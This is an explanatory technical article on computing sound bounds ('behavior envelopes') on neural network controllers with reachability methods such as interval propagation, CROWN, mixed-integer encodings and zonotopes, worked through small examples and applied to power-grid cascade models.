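# Bounding Neural Network Controllers with Reachable Sets for Use in Infrastructure Models

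## What is a behavior envelope, and why use one in place of a learned controller?

A behavior envelope is a bound on everything a controller could output while the system it controls stays within some region of states. Engineers compute such bounds for neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that training tunes for some purpose. The envelope can then replace the network inside a larger model, such as a simulation of how failures spread through a power grid. The larger model uses the limits on the network's output instead of tracking the exact output in each situation.

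The technique belongs to reachability analysis, the part of control engineering that computes every state a system could get into. It matters to infrastructure modelers because researchers keep proposing learned controllers for the grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and energy storage among the tasks for which people have tried reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It also identifies one obstacle to deployment, the need for a controller to perform well in rare but critical emergencies. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes a more modest use, in which models give recommendations to human operators.

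### A battery under neural control

A small neural network can control a battery connected to a power grid. Every few seconds, it reads the battery's charge and the grid frequency, then sets how much power the battery delivers or absorbs. The network is the controller, and the battery and the part of the grid around it are the plant, the physical system being controlled. Discharging the battery lowers its charge and slightly raises the grid frequency, so each reading depends partly on the network's earlier outputs. The controller and plant together form the closed loop.

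If x(k) is the state at step k, π the network and f the physics of the plant, then x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))). Running this formula forward from an exact starting state gives a single path, but the modeler usually knows only that the start lies in some region X₀, with the charge between two values and the frequency between two others. The reachable set R(k) is the set of all states the loop can be in after k steps from a start in X₀. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) defines it step by step, with R(0) = X₀ and R(k+1) the set of all f(x, π(x)) for x in R(k).

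For most loops with a neural controller, nobody can compute that set exactly in reasonable time. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, which contains the true set and usually some impossible states as well. A bound is sound if it leaves out no possible behavior. If a sound bound contains no state in which the battery is empty, the battery never runs empty in the model. If it does contain such states, the battery still might not run empty, because those states might all be impossible.

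An envelope applies the same idea to the controller alone. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) divides the states into small cells, bounds the network's output in each cell, and then lets the controller take any action within the bound. For a network that picks from a list, such as which power line to disconnect, the bound is the set of choices it could make somewhere in the cell. The network's real behavior is always among the allowed behaviors, so any property that holds for all of them also holds for the network. The drawback is that the bound also allows behavior the network would never produce, such as charging hard in one state and discharging hard in the state next to it.

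The range from full charging to full discharging, set by the power rating of the battery's hardware, is already a sound envelope and requires no computation. A computed envelope is useful only to the extent that it is narrower than this range.

### Bounds and simulation runs

Most people find out what a learned controller does by running it many times in simulation. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) reports such a test of a grid controller. Over 50,000 evaluated steps, no power flow calculation failed and no operating point had negative damping, a condition in which oscillations grow. This is good evidence about ordinary operation, but much weaker evidence about rare events. Even if the steps were independent draws from the conditions the controller will meet, a true failure rate of 6 in 100,000 would leave about a 5 percent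 chance of seeing no failures. In fact, successive steps of a simulated episode are not independent, and ordinary sampling is unlikely to produce a grid halfway into a blackout.

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, used both random simulation and reachability analysis on the same system. They simulated a small quadcopter flying past an obstacle for 100 control steps, with a neural network keeping it on a planned path. Seven of a million random runs ended in collisions. At that rate, 100,000 runs would have had about an even chance of finding none. Computing the over-approximated reachable set showed an overlap with the obstacle straight away. The overlap alone did not prove that a collision was possible, because the overlapping points might have been unreachable, but the seven simulated collisions did.

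Samples always lie inside the true set but can miss parts of it, as Everett points out, while a sound bound contains the whole set and may include outputs the controller never produces. Suppose simulations of the battery controller over some region of states gave outputs between 11 and 18 megawatts (MW), and a sound bound over the same region runs from 9 to 21 MW. The true range then covers at least 11 to 18 MW and at most 9 to 21 MW. These results don't show whether the controller can produce outputs between 9 and 11 MW or between 18 and 21 MW.

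Verification tools use both simulation and reachability analysis. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round of a yearly competition for tools that analyze closed loops with neural controllers. One entrant, CORA, starts most problems by searching random simulation runs for a violation. If it finds one, it recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation carries no guarantee. If it finds none, it attempts a proof over the whole region. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) likewise calls testing crucial even though testing gives no formal guarantee. Estimating how often blackouts happen also requires simulation runs, because the bounds discussed here don't include probabilities.

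### States far from the training data

Training shapes a network's behavior through examples. The network still produces outputs in regions with no examples, but training has not checked them. A controller in a closed loop can easily end up in such a region because its own actions help determine the next states. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) argues formally that a learned controller's errors pass through the plant and back into its inputs, so a small error on the training data does not in general guarantee good behavior of the loop. Cascading failures probably make this problem worse, since operating records seldom include a grid with several lines out.

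The evidence is mixed on how learned controllers perform in conditions they weren't trained on. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) tested a learned controller that adds and removes computing capacity for a cloud service. After training on one traffic pattern, it had no service-target violations on three new patterns, but violations rose to 13.7 and 19.1 on two patterns with sudden bursts.

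de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, trained networks to copy an expert program that relieves overloaded lines by reconnecting equipment inside substations. On a 14-bus test grid (a bus is a connection point, roughly a substation), a plain fully connected network chose the expert's action 76.6 percent of the time on familiar grid configurations. With unfamiliar lines out of service the figure was 34.7 percent. The share of simulated days the grid survived fell far less, from 86.3 to 83.7 percent, partly because several different actions often work. The unfamiliar outages were also milder, though: doing nothing at all survived 46.6 percent of days under the familiar outages and 54.2 percent under the unfamiliar ones.

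A neural controller's behavior far from its training data is unknown, but not necessarily bad. In *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025), a controller kept a levitating platform stable at rotation angles 2.5 times larger than any in its training data, though it positioned the platform less accurately.

A bound avoids this uncertainty because it depends only on the network's weights, the simple nonlinear functions between its layers, and the region of inputs, and computing it doesn't involve the training data. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use the function max(0, 2x − 1) + 3 as a toy example of the calculations inside a network. For any x between 10 and 11, its output lies between 22 and 24, whether the training inputs clustered around 10 or never went above 1.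 Real networks combine many such steps and need more elaborate bounding methods, but those methods don't use the training data either. Nath and colleagues computed reachable sets for a wheeled robot following plans from a source that its controller had never trained on, and the robot stayed inside those sets.

A bound can lose its usefulness far from the training data. It may be wide because the network's output varies widely there or because the method of computing the bound overestimates the range, and one cannot tell which from the width alone. In one test by Nath and colleagues, the computed set for a network of 756 neurons grew without limit while the simulated paths stayed bounded. A narrow bound means that the network's output is predictable, but the output can still be wrong.

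### The cascade model

The larger model that concerns infrastructure planners here is a cascade model, a simulation in which the failure of one component shifts load to others and may make them fail in turn. For transmission grids, as *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) notes, modelers commonly use the DC power flow approximation. Despite its name, it describes alternating-current grids. *Identifying Critical Risks of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017) gives its three assumptions: lines have no resistance, voltages have the same magnitude everywhere, and the voltage angles at the two ends of a line differ only slightly. (The angle measures how far one bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of another's.)

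These assumptions make the equations linear. The flow on a line from bus i to bus j is B(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θ is the voltage angle and B measures how readily the line carries power. The net injection at each bus, which is generation minus customer demand, equals the net flow out along the lines. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2020) note in *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* that a connected grid has exactly one set of line flows when the net injections sum to zero.

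In their cascade, some lines then fail, and power redistributes over the remaining grid according to the DC equations. Any line whose flow exceeds its thermal limit trips, or disconnects, and the flows redistribute again. This repeats until every flow is within its limit.

In a made-up example, identical lines join three buses, A, B and C, in a triangle, and a generator at A supplies 90 MW of demand at C. The route through B is twice as long as the direct one, so it carries half as much power, 30 MW compared with 60 MW. The direct line has a limit of 55 MW, so it trips. All 90 MW must then go through B, but the two lines on that route have limits of 80 MW, so they trip too and C loses its supply. With the battery at C, its controller's output determines whether this cascade happens. If the battery delivers 15 MW, the generator sends only 75 MW, the direct line carries 50 MW, and nothing trips.

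Models use different rules for tripping lines. The simulator in *Flipping the Coins* (2026) opens every line that reaches its rating. The model in *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems* (Sami, Biswas and Naeini, 2026) trips only the most overloaded line at each step. In *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026), lines fail with a probability that rises steeply around the limit.

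The DC approximation is fast and reliably solvable, which *The Risk of Cascading Failures in Electrical Grids* (2021) gives as the reason for its popularity. The same paper warns that it leaves out reactive power, the part of the flow that oscillates back and forth without delivering energy, and so understates the load on various lines. Its record against better evidence is uneven:

- *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph* (2025) cites a good statistical match between historical blackouts in the western United States and the output of OPA, a widely used cascade model that relies on DC power flow.
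- *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) compared a DC simulator with one that follows the grid's motion in time. The two tended to agree on the early path of a cascade and to disagree later, and the DC version tended to produce longer cascades.
- *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022) found that a DC analysis underestimated the number of failed buses and missed a collapse caused by instability.

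Because the errors go in both directions, a modeler cannot correct for them by adding a safety margin on one side. Using a sound bound on the controller in a DC model gives guarantees about that model, but it cannot make up for physics the model omits.

Researchers put learned controllers into cascade models by running the neural network. Sami and colleagues trained controllers that disconnect selected lines to stop a cascade, and tested them in simulations on grids of 39, 57 and 118 buses. Each simulation follows one sequence of states. An envelope would let a single calculation cover a region of states, but no published cascade study appears to have used one in place of the controller.

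Doing so requires bounding the controller and then passing the bound to the larger model. On the three-bus grid, bounding the controller shows that the battery's output stays between 9 and 21 MW over the region of interest. The generator must then send between 69 and 81 MW, so the direct line carries between 46 and 54 MW. The line therefore stays under its 55 MW limit for every output the neural network could give, and the cascade never starts. With a looser bound of 6 to 21 MW on the same neural network, the calculated flow would range up to 56 MW, and the model could no longer determine whether the line trips.

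## How can a tool bound a neural network's output over a whole region of states?

The choice of method alone can determine whether a bound is tight enough to answer a question like the one on the three-bus grid. The roughest method takes about twice as long as running the network once. The time an exact method takes can double with every added neuron.

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. Verification researchers mostly study the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A weighted sum is easy to bound, so nearly all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

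A made-up network with two neurons is enough to show how the methods differ. It takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes

N(x) = p − q, where p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x + 1).

When x is negative, p is 0 and N(x) = −(x + 1), which falls from 0 at x = −1 to −1 at x = 0. When x is positive, p = x and N(x) = x − (x + 1) = −1. The true range is therefore [−1, 0].

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. If a layer has weights W and constants b, and its input intervals have midpoints c and half-widths r, then the weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This takes two multiplications per weight, compared with one for running the network.

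In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so p lies in [0, 1]. The sum x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and so does q. Subtracting the intervals gives [0 − 2, 1 − 0] = [−2, 1] for p − q, which is three times as wide as the true range. The bound is too wide because interval arithmetic does not account for p and q depending on the same x. A value of −2 would require p = 0 and q = 2 together, but q is 2 only at x = 1, where p is 1.

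The bounds also depend on how one writes the formula. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) illustrates this with a function that includes (x₁ + x₂)², where both inputs are between −1 and 1. Adding before squaring gives the exact range, [0, 4]. Expanding to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and bounding each term separately gives [−2, 4]. Cutting the input square into 1,024 pieces and bounding each one removes most of the excess.

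The excess width of the intervals tends to build up from one layer to the next. One response, which Sven Gowal and colleagues studied in 2018, is to train the network so that its intervals stay narrow.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to the input by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input y lies between l and u, there are three cases:

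- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and its output is exactly 0.
- If l ≥ 0, it is always on and its output is exactly y.
- If l < 0 < u, it could be on or off, and αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l) for any slope α between 0 and 1.

A neuron is unstable if it could be on or off, and stable otherwise. The upper line for an unstable neuron joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope can be chosen freely.

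In the example q is always on, so q = x + 1 exactly. The neuron p is unstable with l = −1 and u = 1, so αx ≤ p ≤ (x + 1)/2. Subtracting q gives

(α − 1)x − 1 ≤ N(x) ≤ −(x + 1)/2.

The upper limit is never above 0. The lower limit is smallest at x = 1, where it equals α − 2. With slope α = 0, the computed range is [−2, 0]. With α = 1, it is [−1, 0], which is the true range.

Slope 0 is sometimes better. If the network consisted of p alone, slope 0 would give the correct lower limit of 0, while slope 1 would give −1. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output, so setting each neuron's slope separately will sometimes give a looser limit than necessary.

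Early methods used such rules anyway. Fast-Lin made the lower line parallel to the upper one, which gives a slope of 1/2 and a lower limit of −1.5 in the example. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise. This rule minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. On [−1, 1] it chooses slope 1 and gives the correct lower limit of −1. Shrinking the region to [−1, 0.9] makes the bound worse, because the rule then chooses slope 0 and the lower limit drops to −1.9, although slope 1 would still give −1.

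Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead tune the slopes by following the gradient, much as in training, a method known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. In the example, the lower limit α − 2 rises with α, so the search ends at α = 1. In larger networks, the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, so tuning all the slopes together can give tighter bounds than a linear program that holds l and u fixed.

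CROWN works backward from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron with one of its two bounding lines. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line for neurons with positive weights and the upper line for those with negative weights. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound depends only on the input.

One such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li and colleagues. But each neuron needs its own l and u, and the tightest way to get them is to run a separate pass for each neuron. A network with m layers of n neurons needs about mn passes, each through up to m layers of n² weights, so the total computation is of order m²n³, as Zhang and colleagues report. In 2018 they bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

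### Box bounds and affine bounds

With slope 1, the relaxation shows more than the range [−1, 0]. It shows that

−1 ≤ N(x) ≤ −(x + 1)/2.

The range [−1, 0] is a box bound, which has the same two limits for every state in the region. The inequality is an affine bound, whose limits are linear functions of the state. The two bounds agree at x = −1, but the affine bound narrows to [−1, −0.5] at x = 0 and to the network's exact output, −1, at x = 1. Averaged over the region, the affine bound is half as wide as the box bound.

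The slope that gives the best box can still give a worse affine bound in part of the region. Slope 0 gives N(x) ≥ −(x + 1), which is exact only for x ≤ 0, and slope 1 gives N(x) ≥ −1, which is exact only for x ≥ 0. Both inequalities hold throughout the region, and the higher of the two limits equals N(x) at every point, so it makes sense to keep both if the larger model accepts several linear constraints.

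A controller is useful because its output responds to the state, but a box bound discards that relationship. A grid model that uses a box bound can combine a very low frequency with the battery's lowest output, even if the network always increases the battery's discharge when the frequency drops. Jafarpour and colleagues describe this as treating the controller as an adversary, and they use local affine bounds to avoid it in closed loops.

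### Exact encoding as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU exactly, with one yes-or-no variable δ for each unstable neuron. If y is the neuron's input and a its output, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ y, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ y − l(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

Setting δ = 1 forces a = y, so the neuron is on, and setting δ = 0 forces a = 0, so it is off. A general-purpose solver then finds the smallest and largest outputs that satisfy all the constraints. In the example, δ = 0 restricts x to [−1, 0] and gives outputs from −1 to 0, while δ = 1 restricts x to [0, 1] and gives an output of −1, so the full range is [−1, 0]. Linear relaxation with slope 1 gave the same bounds but couldn't show that they were exact.

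If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to a ≥ 0, a ≥ y and a ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l). These form a triangle around the ReLU, a relaxation that Xu and colleagues credit to Rüdiger Ehlers's 2017 work. The resulting linear program is sound and much faster to solve than the mixed-integer version, though still slow compared with CROWN.

With k unstable neurons, an exact solver may have to try 2ᵏ on/off combinations in the worst case. Stable neurons need no δ, so narrowing l and u first can leave fewer combinations to try. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake published an influential version of the encoding in 2019. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the tool α,β-CROWN still uses it for smaller networks, after α-CROWN has tightened the limits on each neuron.

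### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound splits the region into pieces, bounds the output on each piece with a fast method, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. Rudy Bunel and colleagues set out the general framework for neural networks in 2018.

Suppose a modeler wants to prove that N(x) never falls below −1.3, using only interval propagation. Over the whole region the lower limit is −2, which is too low. After a split at 0, the left half has a lower limit of −1 and needs no more work, but the right half still has −2. Cutting the right half in two gives −1.5 on each part, and cutting it into quarters gives −1.25, which completes the proof with five pieces in all. Linear relaxation needs only two pieces, whatever rule it uses for the slope, because after the split at 0 both neurons are stable on each side and the relaxation is exact.

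At every stage, the lowest of the pieces' lower limits is a sound lower limit for the whole region. A tool that runs out of time can therefore still return a valid envelope, though a wider one.

The efficiency depends on where the tool splits. α,β-CROWN often splits the input whose uncertainty moves the bound most. This is the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ is its coefficient in the affine lower bound and uᵢ − lᵢ is the width of its range. Li and colleagues explain that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. But halving every input once gives 64 pieces for a controller with six inputs and about 10³⁰ for one with a hundred.

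With many inputs, tools usually split on neurons instead. One branch assumes that p is on, and the other that it is off. On the "off" branch, x ≤ 0 and N(x) = −(x + 1). Minimizing this expression over the original region gives −2 at x = 1, which is outside the branch. β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, addresses this by building the branch's condition into the bound. Since x ≤ 0, adding βx for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression, so −(x + 1) + βx is still a sound lower bound on the branch. With β = 1, it equals −1 everywhere. The tool tunes β in the same way as α and is named after both.

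Some branches contain no inputs. For example, no x makes p on and q off, because p is on only when x > 0 and q is off only when x < −1. Xu and colleagues showed that linear bounds alone can miss such contradictions and leave the question unanswered even after every neuron has been split. Their method calls a linear-program solver to check for contradictions only when necessary. It ran around 30 times faster than basic branch-and-bound that uses linear programs throughout.

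### Why exact answers are hard

Exact verification of a ReLU network means deciding whether any input in a given region makes the output violate a given linear condition. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves them quickly in every case.

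Once the on-or-off state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly check whether a violation exists with those states. Finding the right combination of states is hard because v neurons have 2ᵛ possible combinations. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, note that describing the set of all outputs exactly can also take up to 2ᵛ convex pieces.

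To see why no shortcut is likely, consider 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, turns such lists into networks with one hidden layer. The construction works with weights like these:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
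2. Each clause becomes a neuron. For "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", the neuron is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). For inputs of 0 or 1, it equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
3. One output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
4. Two further neurons per input compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The other output is the sum of these terms, and it rules out half-true inputs.

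The 3-SAT clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes the clause output at least 1 and the other output at most 0. A fast exact verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a controller with few inputs can be much easier to analyze. If the battery controller had two inputs and one layer of 64 neurons, each neuron would switch between on and off along a line in the plane of inputs. Sixty-four lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 pieces, so at most 2,081 of the 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) combinations of neuron states could occur.

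### What size of network can tools bound?

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which tools try to prove or refute stated properties of neural networks within a time limit. It tests networks in isolation, though some include a model of the plant. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 round had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The July 2026 round ranked 13 tools on 30 benchmarks.

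α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without branching. It produced 544 proofs, a little over a quarter of the winner's total, though it also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

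The results of α,β-CROWN on a selection of benchmarks show that the number of parameters (weights and constants) says little about difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a neural quadcopter controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
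| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The winning tool had no trouble with the largest network in the table, but it failed on more than a third of the questions about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Difficulty also depends heavily on the width of the input region. The transformer questions let each pixel change by only 1/255 of its range, whereas the safety certificates had to hold over a whole bounded state space. Even a tiny network can be hard to verify, as in the 275-parameter quadcopter benchmark, where only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything.

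Tools for verifying networks of the size used in simple controllers have improved quickly. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each. In 2017, the original verification runs on them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 verification questions about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The taxiing benchmark is the closest to what a behavior envelope needs. Each of its 60 queries checks whether the controller's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear function of its inputs, which is an affine bound. α,β-CROWN and eight other tools settled all 60, confirming 59 bounds and refuting one. SuperSimple confirmed only 14, so most of these bounds needed more than a single relaxation, even with four inputs.

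The control benchmarks in the table have at most six inputs, while a grid controller might read hundreds of measurements. The competition includes networks with up to 402 inputs that predict power-flow solutions, but the tools only have to verify them for changes around a known load profile. It is an open question how well the tools would handle a controller with that many inputs over a wide range of grid states.

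Software that implements a sound method can still have bugs. The organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Such a count would miss some errors. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than the winner did. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark may not expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof, because its designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples. It would be sensible to check an envelope with a second tool before a safety study relies on it.

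## How is the bound carried around the loop between controller and plant?

A bound on the network's output is valid only for one region of states. When the battery acts on that output, its charge and the grid frequency change, and the next reading may lie outside the region. To cover a whole time horizon, a tool must also bound the states the plant could move to, then bound the network's output again over those states.

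### One control period at a time

Most digital controllers use sample-and-hold: they read the state at fixed intervals and keep their output constant in between. Kochdumper and colleagues set out the calculation for one such interval, the control period:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the loop could be in when the controller takes its reading.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
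3. Pair the states with the outputs to get a set of possible combinations.
4. Enclose everything the plant could do during the period, starting from any of those combinations. Because the output stays constant, the tool can treat it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero.
5. Drop the output from the result. This leaves a set of possible states at the next reading, where the cycle starts again.

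The fourth step produces a set for the end of the period and another that covers every moment within it. A safety check needs the second set too, because the battery could cross a limit and come back between two readings.

If every step is sound, so is the result for the whole horizon. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves this by induction. Let Φ be the function that takes the state at one reading to the state at the next. At the start, the computed set contains the true reachable set R(0). If the computed set at step k contains R(k), then applying Φ to it gives a set that contains Φ(R(k)), which is R(k+1). The tool encloses that larger set, so it keeps every possible state. It also carries forward any impossible states, and each cycle can add more.

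Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to a discretized plant, which moves from one reading to the next by a fixed numerical formula, as in a simulator. A proof about the continuous plant also needs bounds on the formula's error and on the plant's motion between readings. Existing methods can supply both, but a modeler should check whether a given tool includes them.

### Enclosing the plant's motion with Taylor models

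Most plants follow differential equations that have no simple exact solution. Many tools enclose the solutions with Taylor models, which Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino introduced. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that is guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how to build one. As a made-up example, suppose x follows dx/dt = −x and starts at some x₀ between −1 and 1, and we want to bound x for times t from 0 to 0.1.

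1. It finds a polynomial by Picard iteration, which inserts the current guess into the right-hand side of the equation, integrates, and repeats. Starting from the constant x₀, the first pass gives x₀(1 − t) and the second gives x₀(1 − t + t²/2).
2. It guesses an error interval, say ±0.0002.
3. It inserts the polynomial plus the interval into the equation and integrates once more. The result differs from the polynomial by at most t³/6 + 0.0002t, which is about 0.00019 at t = 0.1.
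4. Since 0.00019 is less than 0.0002, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that every true solution stays within 0.0002 of the polynomial. With a larger result, the tool would have tried a wider interval.

At t = 0.1 the state is 0.905x₀, to within 0.0002. We can still tell from this formula which final states come from which initial states, whereas a box would give only the range of x, about −0.905 to 0.905. A chain of such steps is called a flowpipe, and a tool may need several steps for each control period.

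Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the point they are expanded around. For some functions, they are inaccurate beyond a certain distance from that point, whatever their degree. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²), which is smooth for real x but infinite at the imaginary numbers ±0.2i, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only for x within 0.2 of 0. Between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which approximates the function over the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

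The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that some networks use in place of the ReLU, has the same weakness. A steeper sigmoid narrows the set that a Taylor polynomial can cover, and this limit is tightest around the states where a controller switches modes. The choice of polynomial makes no difference when the plant's equations are polynomials, and only a modest difference for functions without such singular points. The sines and cosines in AC power-flow equations have no such points, so in a grid model this problem would probably come mainly from the controller.

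### Keeping the link between state and output

Methods differ most in how they pair states with outputs. To see why this matters, suppose the two-neuron network N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) controls a plant whose state x starts between −1 and 1, and each control period adds the network's output to the state. The next state is x + N(x), which equals x − (x + 1) = −1 when x is negative and x − 1 when x is positive. Its true range is [−1, 0].

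An input-output method gives the plant calculation only the range of the network's output. Adding that range, [−1, 0], to the state range, [−1, 1], gives [−2, 1] for the next state. This set is three times as wide as the true one, even though the bound on the network was exact. The next state could reach −2 only if the network output −1 at x = −1, where it actually outputs 0. The method includes −2 because it treats the controller as an adversary that can produce any output in the range at any state.

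A functional method uses bounds that depend on the state. Linear relaxation gives −(x + 1) ≤ N(x) ≤ −(x + 1)/2, and adding x to all three parts gives

−1 ≤ x + N(x) ≤ (x − 1)/2.

The right-hand side is at most 0, so the computed range is [−1, 0], which is exact.

The lower limit here comes from relaxation slope 0, which gave the looser box bound for the network alone. In the loop, slope 1 gives the looser bound, x + N(x) ≥ x − 1, where the right side can be as low as −2. The relaxation that is tightest for the controller alone may therefore not be the tightest once the controller is connected to a plant.

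One remedy is to bound the controller and plant together. Li and colleagues give α,β-CROWN the whole function f(x, π(x)), so the tool bounds the next state directly. In their basic version, each step ends with a box, which the next step starts from. This keeps the link between the state and the controller's output within a step but discards any links among the state variables between steps.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) keep track of dependencies between uncertain quantities by giving each one a labeled symbol that can take any value from −1 to 1. If s is such a symbol, then s − s is 0, whereas interval arithmetic would give [−2, 2].

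They also point out that several other methods use one tool for the plant and another for the network, and lose the link when they pass a set between the two. NNV, for example, combines CORA's plant analysis with a separate method for the network. Another approach, which combines CROWN with linear programs, keeps the link within a control step but loses it from one step to the next.

Functional methods usually take more computation than input-output methods, which work with any software that can bound a network. One functional method fits a polynomial to sampled outputs of the network, then solves a mixed-integer program to find a sound limit on the polynomial's error. Trapiello and colleagues note that this method scales poorly with the number of inputs and that the tool must repeat the process for every output.

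### Boxes, zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A tool can preserve only the links between variables that its sets can represent. A box stores a range for each variable and no links. A zonotope is a center plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its own symbol between −1 and 1. Variables that share a symbol vary together, so a zonotope can store linear links. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of symbols, such as s₁³s₂, so it can store curved links too.

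The pairs (x, N(x)) from the example lie on a bent line. If x = s₁, a tool could store the output in these ways:

| Shape | Output | Range of next state |
|---|---|---|
| Box | −0.5 + 0.5s₂ | [−2, 1] |
| Zonotope | −0.75 − 0.5s₁ + 0.25s₂ | [−1.5, 0] |
| Polynomial zonotope | −0.9375 − 0.5s₁ + 0.5s₁² + 0.0625s₂ | [−1.125, 0.125] |
| True set | N(s₁) | [−1, 0] |

The symbol s₂ stands for the part of the output that the shape cannot link to the state. The box puts all of the variation in s₂, while the polynomial zonotope puts an eighth as much there. The zonotope gives a wider range than the two affine bounds because its upper and lower limits must have the same slope.

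A zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its center, so it cannot closely fit a curved set. A polynomial zonotope can have a curved shape, and applying any polynomial to it adds no error. Other functions still require an error term. Xie and Alanwar show that no polynomial zonotope can match the graph of a sigmoid exactly.

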